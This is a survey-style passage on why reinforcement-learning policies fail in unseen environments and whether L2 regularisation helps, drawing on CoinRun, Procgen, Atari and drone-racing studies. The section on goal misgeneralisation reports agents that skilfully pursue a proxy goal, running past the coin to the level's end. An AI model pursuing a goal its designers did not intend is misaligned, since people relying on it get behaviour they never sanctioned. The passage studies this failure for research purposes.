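A crash scores zero, and a slow finish scores less than a fast one. The score depends on the tracks in the test set, so it is suitable for ranking policies that flew the same tracks but not policies from different papers.

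## Why do policies fail in environments they have not seen?

Training rewards a policy only for what it does in the training contexts, and many rules can produce the same good actions there. A network may learn to avoid obstacles in general, or it may learn where the obstacles are in 200 particular levels, and both rules earn the same return until the levels change. The main explanations for the drop in performance are that the policy has memorised a routine, that it relies on incidental features of the image, or that training leaves the agent uncertain about its new environment and the policy does not account for that uncertainty. Controlled experiments, mostly in small environments, have isolated the first two as causes. The third has strong theoretical support and has been clearly demonstrated on an artificial task, but results on Procgen are only consistent with it. None of these experiments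 measures how much each cause contributes to the drop on a large benchmark, and the causes may well overlap.

### Memorised routines

If a game always starts in the same way and contains no randomness, a fixed list of actions earns the same score every time. A policy can then do well without using the screen. Similarly, a drone policy trained on a single track can memorise one trajectory. Most Atari 2600 games are deterministic, so *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions", which means that at each step, with a fixed probability, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. If that probability is 0.25, a list of 20 actions, each different from the one before, is executed unaltered only about 0.3% of the time. Unlike a memorised list, a policy that uses the screen can correct for a repeated action. A large fall in score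 under sticky actions therefore suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because random repeats also make the game harder for a policy that uses the screen.

A policy that uses its observations can also depend on its own routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, travels along a corridor and has to finish at the goal of the matching colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but a trained policy takes one row of the corridor after a green signal and the other row after a purple one. The agent's position then reveals which signal it received, so the network can discard the signal without losing any return.

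Suau and colleagues trained PPO in this maze and then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one row to the other. The policies could no longer choose the correct goal reliably, and the average return over 10 trials fell. The ice led only to routes that were also possible in the original maze, and a policy that remembered the signal would have lost little. Suau and colleagues call this problem policy confounding. The policy itself creates a correlation, here between position and signal, and the network comes to rely on it. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, and its position reveals little about the signal. The correlation appears as the policy settles on particular routes.

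### Incidental features of the image

*Sonic the Hedgehog* shows a timer on screen. A policy that always plays a level the same way reaches each obstacle at the same time, so the timer can be as good a guide to the next action as the obstacle. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that policies trained on 47 Sonic levels relied on such features. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. A policy that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

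Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the Nature-CNN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Test reward was still far below 5,000. It isn't strictly comparable with that figure because the test episodes began from various points within the levels, but the scoreboard probably accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

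Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for cases where a policy overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics. To isolate it, they kept the dynamics and rewards fixed and changed only the observations:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The underlying state s includes information such as object positions in a game. The function f produces features that mean the same in every context, g_θ produces features, such as the background, that depend on the context θ, and h combines the two. Only g_θ changes with the context, so any gap between training and test return must come from the observations.

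The effect is easiest to follow in a linear control problem, where the observation contains two encodings of the state. One has 100 numbers and is the same in every level. The other has 1,000 numbers and differs from level to level. In a single training level, the policy can compute its action from either encoding or from any blend of them:

action = α × (action from the shared encoding) + (1 − α) × (action from the level's own encoding)

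Every value of α gives the same actions, and so the same return, in that level. In a new level the level-specific encoding changes, and only α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues proved, for a one-step version of the problem, that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part. In experiments on the full version, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. These experiments isolate the cause more cleanly than the Sonic result does, but in an artificial setting where the irrelevant features are perfectly informative during training.

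### Uncertainty about the environment

Even a network that has learned everything its training data can teach may favour a strategy that works less well in new environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of the enclosures. Peeking succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. With enough practice, the robot can read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it then reads only 90% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better in new zoos, despite being the worse strategy in every training zoo.

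Each map shows exactly where the otters are, so in the usual sense the problem is fully observed. But a limited number of training zoos cannot teach the robot to read every map, and in a new zoo the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. Let D be the evidence from the training contexts, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. Each M includes a possible answer to how the environment behaves in contexts the agent has not visited. In the *epistemic POMDP*, every episode draws one M from this distribution and keeps its identity hidden while the agent acts in it. A policy's expected return is then:

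J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues show that this equals the expected return at test time if the prior behind P(M | D) is correct. The policy that generalises best is therefore the best one for the partially observed problem. It may differ from the best policy for any particular environment consistent with the evidence.

A guessing game shows how much this can matter. An agent keeps guessing until it names the hidden answer. Given its training, the three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

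| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Try the answers in order of probability, never repeating one | 1.7 |
| No memory, sampling in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 2.9 |
| No memory, sampling from the probabilities themselves | 3 |
| Always name the likeliest answer | 1 in half the cases; never succeeds in the other half |

Elimination needs one guess half the time, two guesses 30% of the time and three guesses 20% of the time, which averages 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7. A memoryless policy that picks the correct answer with probability q needs 1/q guesses on average. Guessing each answer with its own probability of being correct therefore takes 0.5/0.5 + 0.3/0.3 + 0.2/0.2 = 3 guesses on average, no better than choosing uniformly at random. The best memoryless policy picks the less likely answers more often than that, choosing the three with probabilities of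 about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

Naming the most likely answer would be the best strategy if the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification. Here it is the worst of the four strategies because the episode continues after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues therefore argue that generalisation poses a problem in reinforcement learning that supervised learning doesn't have.

One experiment tested the argument by turning FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, into a guessing task. Each wrong guess carried a penalty of 1, and an episode ended after a correct guess or 20 attempts. After training on 10,000 images, DQN either guessed a new image correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. A variant that kept DQN's first guess and then guessed at random performed equally well in training and better on new images. It used the same network, so better image recognition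 can't explain the improvement. A version that ruled out answers it had already tried also generalised better than DQN. In this task, the experiment separates the effect of ignoring uncertainty from the effect of failing to recognise images.

The theory also covers rare mistakes with large penalties. Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the environments that fit the evidence and −199 per step in the other 1%. Always pressing is optimal in 99% of these environments, but its expected reward across all of them is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step. Pressing at random half the time gives −0.5, and never pressing gives 0. Ghosh and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still do worse on average than random actions.

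Making a policy more random in every situation doesn't reliably help it generalise. The best policy may need to act decisively in familiar situations and experiment only in unfamiliar ones, but a standard bonus for random behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about. Keshari's Procgen results fit this explanation, since sampled actions did far better than greedy ones in miner but worse in fruitbot. Agents trained to imitate players who had to explore also did better on new levels, which fits too. But neither experiment measured the agent's uncertainty, so both results may have other explanations.

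### Ensembles of policies

Ghosh and colleagues based a training method, LEEP, on their theory. It trains four PPO policies together, each on its own set of levels drawn with replacement from the 200 training levels, so each set repeats some levels and omits others. The differences between the sets represent uncertainty about unseen levels. Each policy learns to maximise return on its own set, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

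LEEP's combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three members might give "left" a probability of 0.9, while the fourth gives "right" 0.9. Averaging would give left 0.7 and right 0.3. LEEP's rule gives each 0.5, so an action can stay likely even if only one member favours it.

The experiments used four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, with five runs per game. LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns than PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and matched it in bigfish. Its training returns were equal or higher, and its gap was smaller in all four games. LEEP's four policies together received as much experience as a single PPO policy, so extra data doesn't explain the gains. With the number of maze levels cut to 50, PPO's test return fell during training until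 it was lower than at the random start, while LEEP's did not.

In the maze environment, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, and averaging the members' probabilities also worked less well than LEEP's rule for combining them. These results support the method's design but don't establish why PPO failed. The penalty might help simply by keeping each policy from overfitting to its own levels, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four resampled sets of levels only crudely approximate the range of possible environments.

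An ensemble can also help when its members train after reinforcement learning has finished. In policy distillation, a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher" on a fixed set of states. Earlier work had found that the student sometimes does better than its teacher in test contexts. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why, and which states the student should learn from. They average the outputs of N students and prove a bound of the following form:

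best possible test return − ensemble's test return ≤ A × (κB + C/√N)

A, B and C depend on the task, the data and the networks. The number κ measures how poorly the training contexts cover the full range of variation. For evenly spaced rotations in a plane, κ is 1.41 with two training contexts, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight. Adding students shrinks only the C term, and better coverage shrinks only the κ term. The proof assumes a teacher that is perfect in the training contexts, infinitely wide student networks, smooth dynamics and contexts related by a symmetry such as rotation. The bound may also be too loose to guarantee any improvement in practice, so the researchers tested its predictions with ordinary networks.

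In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target from shoulder positions arranged in a circle around the target. The students trained on a few positions and were then tested on arbitrary ones. The table shows their average returns over 20 seeds.

| Training positions | Students in ensemble | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
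| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

One student with eight training positions did better than 100 students with four, so wider coverage helped more than a larger ensemble. But the ensemble's gain from 0.78 to 0.98 came without new data or a change in training return. Averaging cancels some of the chance differences between networks that behaved alike on the training states but differently elsewhere, so part of the original shortfall must have come from these differences.

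The second test used a grid world of four connected rooms, where most of the theorem's assumptions fail. The PPO teacher averaged 0.92 in training contexts and 0.74 in test contexts. Ensembles of 10 students generalised better than single students on every dataset, and students did better when their data went beyond the teacher's usual routes. The ensemble trained on the teacher's behaviour from more varied starting points did significantly better than the teacher in test contexts. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many environment steps as training the teacher.

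### Exploration as an aid to generalisation

In a single environment, exploration only has to find a good route. Once the agent has found the best one, learning what to do in other states adds nothing to its return. But exploring those states can help the agent generalise to new environments, even if it never needs them in training.

Wide exploration helps when a test begins in a state the agent could have reached during training, because the agent can practise there. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) examines why exploration also helps in contexts the agent could not have reached. Its experiment uses a cross-shaped grid world with the goal at the centre. Each of four training tasks starts at the end of a different arm and has its own background colour, so on the best routes the colour alone determines the correct action. For instance, blue might always mean "move down".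 The test uses new colours, which the agent could not have reached in training because no action changes the background.

PPO spent most of its training on these direct routes and failed to generalise to new colours. But passages between the ends of the arms let an exploring agent visit every arm against every training background, so that colour no longer predicts the right action. Explore-Go runs a separate exploration policy for a random number of steps at the start of each episode. PPO then takes over and learns only from its own part of the episode. Over 100 seeds, policies trained this way generalised to the new colours. The comparison suggests that wider experience breaks a correlation that the agent's own narrow routes had created. Policy confounding in the T-shaped maze is the same kind of problem.

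A version of the robot-arm test with varied starting poses supports this explanation. Adding other starting poses at the same training positions raised a single student's test return from 0.39 to 0.48 with poses chosen to match the task's rotational symmetry, and to 0.49 with random poses. Average training return fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.11 and 1.14 respectively. The variety of the data apparently mattered more than an exact match to the symmetry. Explore-Go also improved generalisation on Procgen, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism but does not confirm it, because the experimenters did not control which correlations the games contained.

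### Skill directed at the wrong goal

A policy that fails in a new environment may bump into walls or stand still, or it may act skilfully but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability. It requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test environment. It can happen even when the reward function is correct.

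In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so moving right is a proxy for reaching the coin and earns the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. On 50,000 new levels with the coin moved, the agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. Without the script for comparison, 59% would have looked like partial success at pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues instead compared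 their agent with one that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may still have had a little influence on its behaviour.

The agent might have learned to seek the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet its value function, which estimates future return, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent's policy and value function had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

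Changing the coin's position in training confirmed the cause. Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in only 2% of training levels, and goal misgeneralisation became much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins in any position. Adding more ordinary levels would not have separated the two goals, because the coin is at the end of all of them. So training on more levels, which largely closed the gap in the original CoinRun experiment, does not necessarily prevent this failure.

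A little variation in training isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until it could appear across quite a large area. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that generates several candidate goals. A person chose between two of them, and the agent then trained on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward, and reached the coin 71.70% of the time. This is adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation, because the method used images from test-type levels and trained the agent further on those levels.

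When several proxies fit the training data equally well, the data cannot determine which one the agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, matching the original target's colour rather than its shape.

Brown and Young studied such choices systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They used PPO to train 108 agents in small mazes, each on a different curriculum. Twelve agents learned to reach a single type of object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained in two stages, with a goal for each. They then tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, some of which had unfamiliar colours and shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which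 object the agent reached first. Another 190 curricula included distracting objects during training.

The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were surprisingly consistent, even though nothing in training had required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

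Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, but the pattern depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross favoured other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond favoured other red objects. A general rule that either colour or shape dominates would therefore be unreliable.

Preferences learned from earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature and produced only a weak preference for the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

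Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its curriculum. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. The error rose to 0.204 when the model used only the final training stage, but only to 0.153 when it used both stages without their order. Earlier training therefore affected how agents behaved in new environments, but the order of the stages explained little of the variation. Each agent had only one training seed, and the study used a single network architecture and one type of maze, so the strength of particular preferences may differ in other settings.

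## Does L2 regularisation improve generalisation?

L2 regularisation sometimes raises scores in unseen environments, but it is less reliable than its reputation. It narrowed the gap between training and test scores on CoinRun, and a small amount helped a drone-racing policy on new tracks. In two other CoinRun experiments, it left test scores almost unchanged. The best-known Atari study combined L2 with dropout, and dropout accounts for at least part of the gain. The largest measured benefits of L2 are in the training environment, so they are not evidence of transfer.

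### How the penalty changes a weight

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ). L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖², with a coefficient λ that sets its strength:

penalised loss = L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The penalty contributes λw to the gradient for a single weight w. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent therefore makes this update:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

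Each update shrinks the weight slightly and then takes the usual gradient step. For example, let w = 2, η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and ∂L/∂w = 0.5. The new weight is 1.948, compared with 1.95 without the penalty. This small difference accumulates over many updates. If the loss does not depend on the weight, the weight shrinks by 0.1% per update and falls from 2 to about 0.74 after 1,000 updates. A weight that affects the loss settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, at ∂L/∂w = −λw.

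*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats "weight decay" as another name for L2 regularisation. For plain gradient descent the two are indeed equivalent. Most deep reinforcement learning uses the Adam optimiser, however, and there they differ. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. Leaving out some small corrections, the two versions are:

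L2 in the loss: w ← w − η m/√v, where m and v include the penalty's gradient λw

Decoupled weight decay (AdamW): w ← w − η m/√v − ηλw, where m and v come from the original loss only

When the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Decoupled weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion. The table shows how much the penalty removes from a weight of 0.5 in one update, with η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 10⁻⁴.

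| Typical gradient of the weight | L2 in the loss | Decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

In this example, the same coefficient is 100 to 1,000 times stronger when the penalty is in the loss than when the decay is decoupled. The example uses the learning rate from the CoinRun experiments, whose settings imply about 94,000 updates per run. Over that many updates, decoupled decay at 10⁻⁴ would shrink a weight that receives no other gradient by less than 0.5%. With the penalty in the loss, Adam would bring the same weight close to zero within a few thousand updates.

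AdamW was proposed because L2 regularisation was found to work poorly with Adam. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared AdamW with L2-regularised Adam on simulated robots and found AdamW slightly worse, so the advice from other fields to prefer AdamW may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Coefficients from different papers are also hard to compare. Some papers write the penalty as λ‖θ‖² and others as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which halves its strength for the same λ. The scale of the rewards matters more, because larger rewards make the original loss larger and a fixed penalty then has less effect. Liu and colleagues searched between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for PPO, but between 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻² for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose standard code multiplies rewards by 5 to 100. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025)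 notes that results in deep reinforcement learning can be highly sensitive to the strength of L2 regularisation. Copying a coefficient from another paper is therefore risky, and a failure at one value is weak evidence against the method.

### Results on CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tested L2 regularisation by training IMPALA-CNN on 500 CoinRun levels with L2 coefficients from 0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Without regularisation, the network completed 99.2% of the training levels and 80.3% of new ones. A coefficient of 10⁻⁴ worked best.

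Cobbe and colleagues also tested dropout, which sets each unit to zero with probability p during training so that the network can't depend on a few units. The best value of p was 0.1. Policies with dropout learned more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 512 million steps instead of 256 million, but dropout still had a smaller effect than L2. They plotted the scores without tabulating them, and said that L2 and dropout both noticeably reduced the generalisation gap. Combining L2 with batch normalisation and altered images gave only slightly better test scores than using any one of them, which suggests that the three methods address much the same problem.

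*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) gives exact figures for a similar experiment. That experiment also used 500 levels and 256 million frames, but its network had memory and already used batch normalisation. A completed level is worth 10 points.

| Training method | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation only | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
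| Adding L2 | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| Adding L2 and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

L2 regularisation reduced the gap between training and test return by 0.20 points, but 0.18 of that came from a lower training return. Test return rose by 0.02, which is far smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.2. Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the image during training, raised test return by half a point.

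Bertran and colleagues also compared each policy's average mix of actions with that of the policy trained on unlimited levels. L2 cut the divergence on test levels from 0.57 to 0.19, but the regularised policy completed no more levels than the unregularised one. An average over actions evidently misses something important, perhaps the few moments when a wrong jump is fatal.

Batch normalisation may explain why L2 added so little. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, so the result stays the same if all the weights in the preceding layer are halved. L2 can therefore shrink those weights without simplifying the policy. The two methods don't always combine well. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) added several regularisers to a CoinRun agent already trained with weight decay and altered images, and batch normalisation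 performed worst. The paper suggests that its interaction with weight decay may be the cause. This conflicts with the original CoinRun study, where the combination was the best of those tested.

L2 also failed in a test where only the background changed. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained PPO on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then tested it on that level with a different background. It used the L2 coefficient and dropout rate from Cobbe and colleagues.

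| Method | Success, familiar background | Success, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 34.6% |
| PPO with dropout | 100% | 25.3% |
| PPO with L2 | 98.3% | 34.1% |

The dropout result varied widely between the three runs, so the decline may not be real. The L2 result was almost the same as the baseline. Lee and colleagues' own method, which randomly distorts colours and textures during training, reached 78.1%, so the task was possible. Training on a single level is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that a coefficient tuned for new levels from the same generator may not help when the scenery changes.

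### DQN on variants of Atari games

Many Atari 2600 cartridges include alternative versions of their games, made by the original designers. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, then scored it on nine alternative versions without further learning. Each score is the average over 100 episodes from each of five training runs.

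The player guides a chicken across a busy road in *Freeway*, rescues a miner from a maze in *Hero*, bounces a ball against a wall of bricks in *Breakout*, and shoots rows of aliens from behind shields in *Space Invaders*. The regularised DQN used an L2 coefficient of 10⁻⁴ on all weights, dropout of 0.05 in the three image-processing layers and dropout of 0.1 in the next layer. The table also gives the score from repeating the single best action throughout, and the score of an unregularised DQN trained on the variant itself for 50 million frames.

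| Variant | No regularisation | L2 and dropout | One repeated action | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: faster, denser traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: same, with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero: starts later still | 33.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
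| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: same, with a wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 180.9 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 174.6 | 518.0 |

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine variants, but several of the gains are uncertain. With hidden aliens, the regularised runs had a standard deviation of 258, more than twice the improvement. With the wider ship, the score improved by less than 6 points, and both policies scored lower than repeating a single action would.

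The regularised policy that raised the *Freeway* score from 0.2 to 5.8 may have learned little more than to keep walking, because repeating one action, presumably "up", scores 5.0. It still beat the DQN trained on that variant and improved on the unregularised policy, which hardly ever got across. The variant in which cars change speed is better evidence of skill, because the regularised policy scored 20.6, well above both the unregularised 15.8 and the 7.5 from repeating one action.

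In *Freeway*, regularisation also kept DQN's scores in the denser-traffic variants rising for most of the run. Without it, they rose and then fell as DQN went on improving at the default game, the classic pattern of overfitting. However, Farebrother and colleagues chose the coefficients using *Freeway*, partly on the basis of performance on its variants, so the results for that game are probably somewhat inflated.

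The regularised policies did worse in the default games. After 50 million frames, they scored 25.9 instead of 31.4 in *Freeway*, 6,506 instead of 9,034 in *Hero*, 34.1 instead of 72.5 in *Breakout* and 623 instead of 699 in *Space Invaders*. A smaller gap between the default game and the variant isn't always an improvement. In *Breakout*, the gap shrank from 29.1 points to 3.1, but only because the policy became much worse at the default game, and it became worse at the variant too.

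### Separating L2 from dropout

The main comparison uses L2 and dropout together, so it can't show which helped. An appendix to the study by Farebrother and colleagues tests each alone in *Freeway*, with five strengths of each and five runs per setting. L2 alone improved scores in denser traffic but made little difference when cars changed speed. Moderate dropout helped in both cases, so the rise from 15.8 to 20.6, which is the best evidence of skill in that game, probably came from dropout.

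Adding L2 to dropout also helped at the second-lowest of the five dropout settings, where DQN scored under 15 in the default game with dropout alone but about 20 with a moderate L2 penalty as well. With strong dropout, scores went flat with or without L2. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the network may then favour particular actions regardless of what is on the screen.

Dropout was more useful than L2 in the Atari study but less useful in CoinRun, possibly because the first used DQN and the second used PPO. PPO is designed to learn from data produced by its current policy, and applying dropout only during updates makes the policy being updated differ from the one that played. DQN already learns from a memory of old experience, so this mismatch matters less. Liu and colleagues offer this explanation for a similar pattern in their own experiments, where dropout helped SAC, which also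 learns from a memory, and mostly harmed algorithms that learn only from fresh data. The explanation remains a conjecture because the Atari and CoinRun studies also used different games and networks.

### Fine-tuning after regularised training

The benefit was larger when DQN could continue learning in the variant. Farebrother and colleagues started from the default game's weights and trained for another 50 million frames in each variant. The last column shows a network trained from scratch on the variant for 100 million frames, the same total as the fine-tuned networks.

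| Variant | Fine-tuned, no earlier regularisation | Fine-tuned after L2 and dropout | From scratch, 100M frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: faster, denser traffic | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: same, with harsher collisions | 17.4 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| Freeway: cars change speed | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 5,026.8 |
| Hero: starts later still | 92.5 | 211.0 | 323.5 |
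| Breakout: hidden bricks | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 979.7 |
| Space Invaders: same, with a wider ship | 799.4 | 920.0 | 906.9 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 574.1 | 583.0 | 567.7 |

Fine-tuning from a regularised network gave a higher average score than fine-tuning from an unregularised one in all nine variants. It also beat training from scratch in six, including *Breakout*, where regularisation had lowered the score before fine-tuning. The advantage over the unregularised start appeared early. After 10 million frames in denser *Freeway* traffic, the network with the regularised start scored 20.2, compared with 2.9 for the unregularised one.

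Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps DQN learn more general features. A further experiment, in which they kept only the image-processing layers from the regularised network and reset the rest to random values, supports this in one game but not in another. In *Space Invaders* with moving shields, the score after 50 million frames was 998.1, close to the 1,033.5 from keeping the whole network, so the visual features seem to have been useful. In *Freeway* with denser traffic, it was 0.7, compared with 25.4 from keeping the whole network. The benefit of keeping the whole network there probably came from transferring the habit of moving up, which leads the chicken to its first rewards much sooner.

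These results don't measure zero-shot generalisation, because the network trained in the test environment. As in the main comparison, L2 and dropout were both on during the first stage, so their effects can't be separated. Still, someone who plans to retrain a policy after deployment may reasonably accept a lower initial score in exchange for faster learning later.

### Gains in the training environment

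In the most extensive study of L2 in reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained and tested each policy in the same environment, so they did not test generalisation to new environments. They applied six regularisers to each of four algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. They counted a regulariser as an improvement if its mean return over five runs, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the unregularised mean and a threshold for the task.

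By this criterion, L2 improved 19 of the 36 pairs, or 52.8%, more than any other regulariser in the study. It helped in two thirds of the pairs with harder tasks and a quarter of those with easier ones. Liu and colleagues also applied the same kind of test in reverse and found no pair in which L2 did harm. However, they tuned the L2 strength separately for each algorithm and task, while most of the unregularised policies used default settings. L2 therefore had several chances to show an improvement, although it also did well in a second experiment that sampled five sets of other training settings for each algorithm.

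PPO and the other algorithms in the study train separate policy and value networks. On six of the tasks, Liu and colleagues compared penalising one network with penalising both.

| Network with the L2 penalty | Pairs improved |
|---|---|
| Policy only | 58.3% |
| Value only | 16.7% |
| Both | 37.5% |

L2 regularisation may harm value networks more than policy networks because pulling the weights towards zero distorts the scale of the outputs. A value network has to get that scale right, while a policy only has to rank its actions correctly. DQN has no separate policy network, so an L2 penalty on it affects its value estimates. This may partly explain why regularised DQN did worse in its default games, though dropout could equally have caused the decline.

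These results show that L2 need not reduce training return. A higher training return could also improve performance in unseen environments, but it could just as well come with a larger generalisation gap, and the study did not test agents in unseen environments.

### Too much regularisation

A recent drone-racing study, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested L2 regularisation on unseen tracks and reports that a coefficient of 10⁻⁵ gave the best results. Values of 10⁻⁴ or more lowered performance or made training unstable, although 10⁻⁴ worked best in CoinRun. The paper calls its penalty both L2 regularisation and weight decay, so its coefficient and the one used in CoinRun may not describe the same operation.

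The paper's other results support the claim that L2 helped, but they don't establish by how much. The full method scored 0.1652 on unseen tracks. Runs with L2 disabled scored 0.1004 when the training tracks stayed fixed, and about 10% more, or 0.111, when the method replaced tracks as the policy stopped improving on them. The full method's score is nearly 50% higher than 0.111, but the runs without L2 were meant to compare ways of replacing tracks, and the paper does not present this difference as the effect of L2.

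Too strong a penalty also seemed to lower scores in the default game of *Freeway* when Farebrother and colleagues used L2 alone, with coefficients from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Small coefficients were too weak to prevent overfitting to the default game.

### Why L2 might help

The standard explanation is that smaller weights lead to simpler functions, which are more likely to predict new data correctly. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, a change in those inputs alters the sum by at most the size of the change times the length of the weight vector. Shorter weight vectors therefore make the output less sensitive to small differences between environments.

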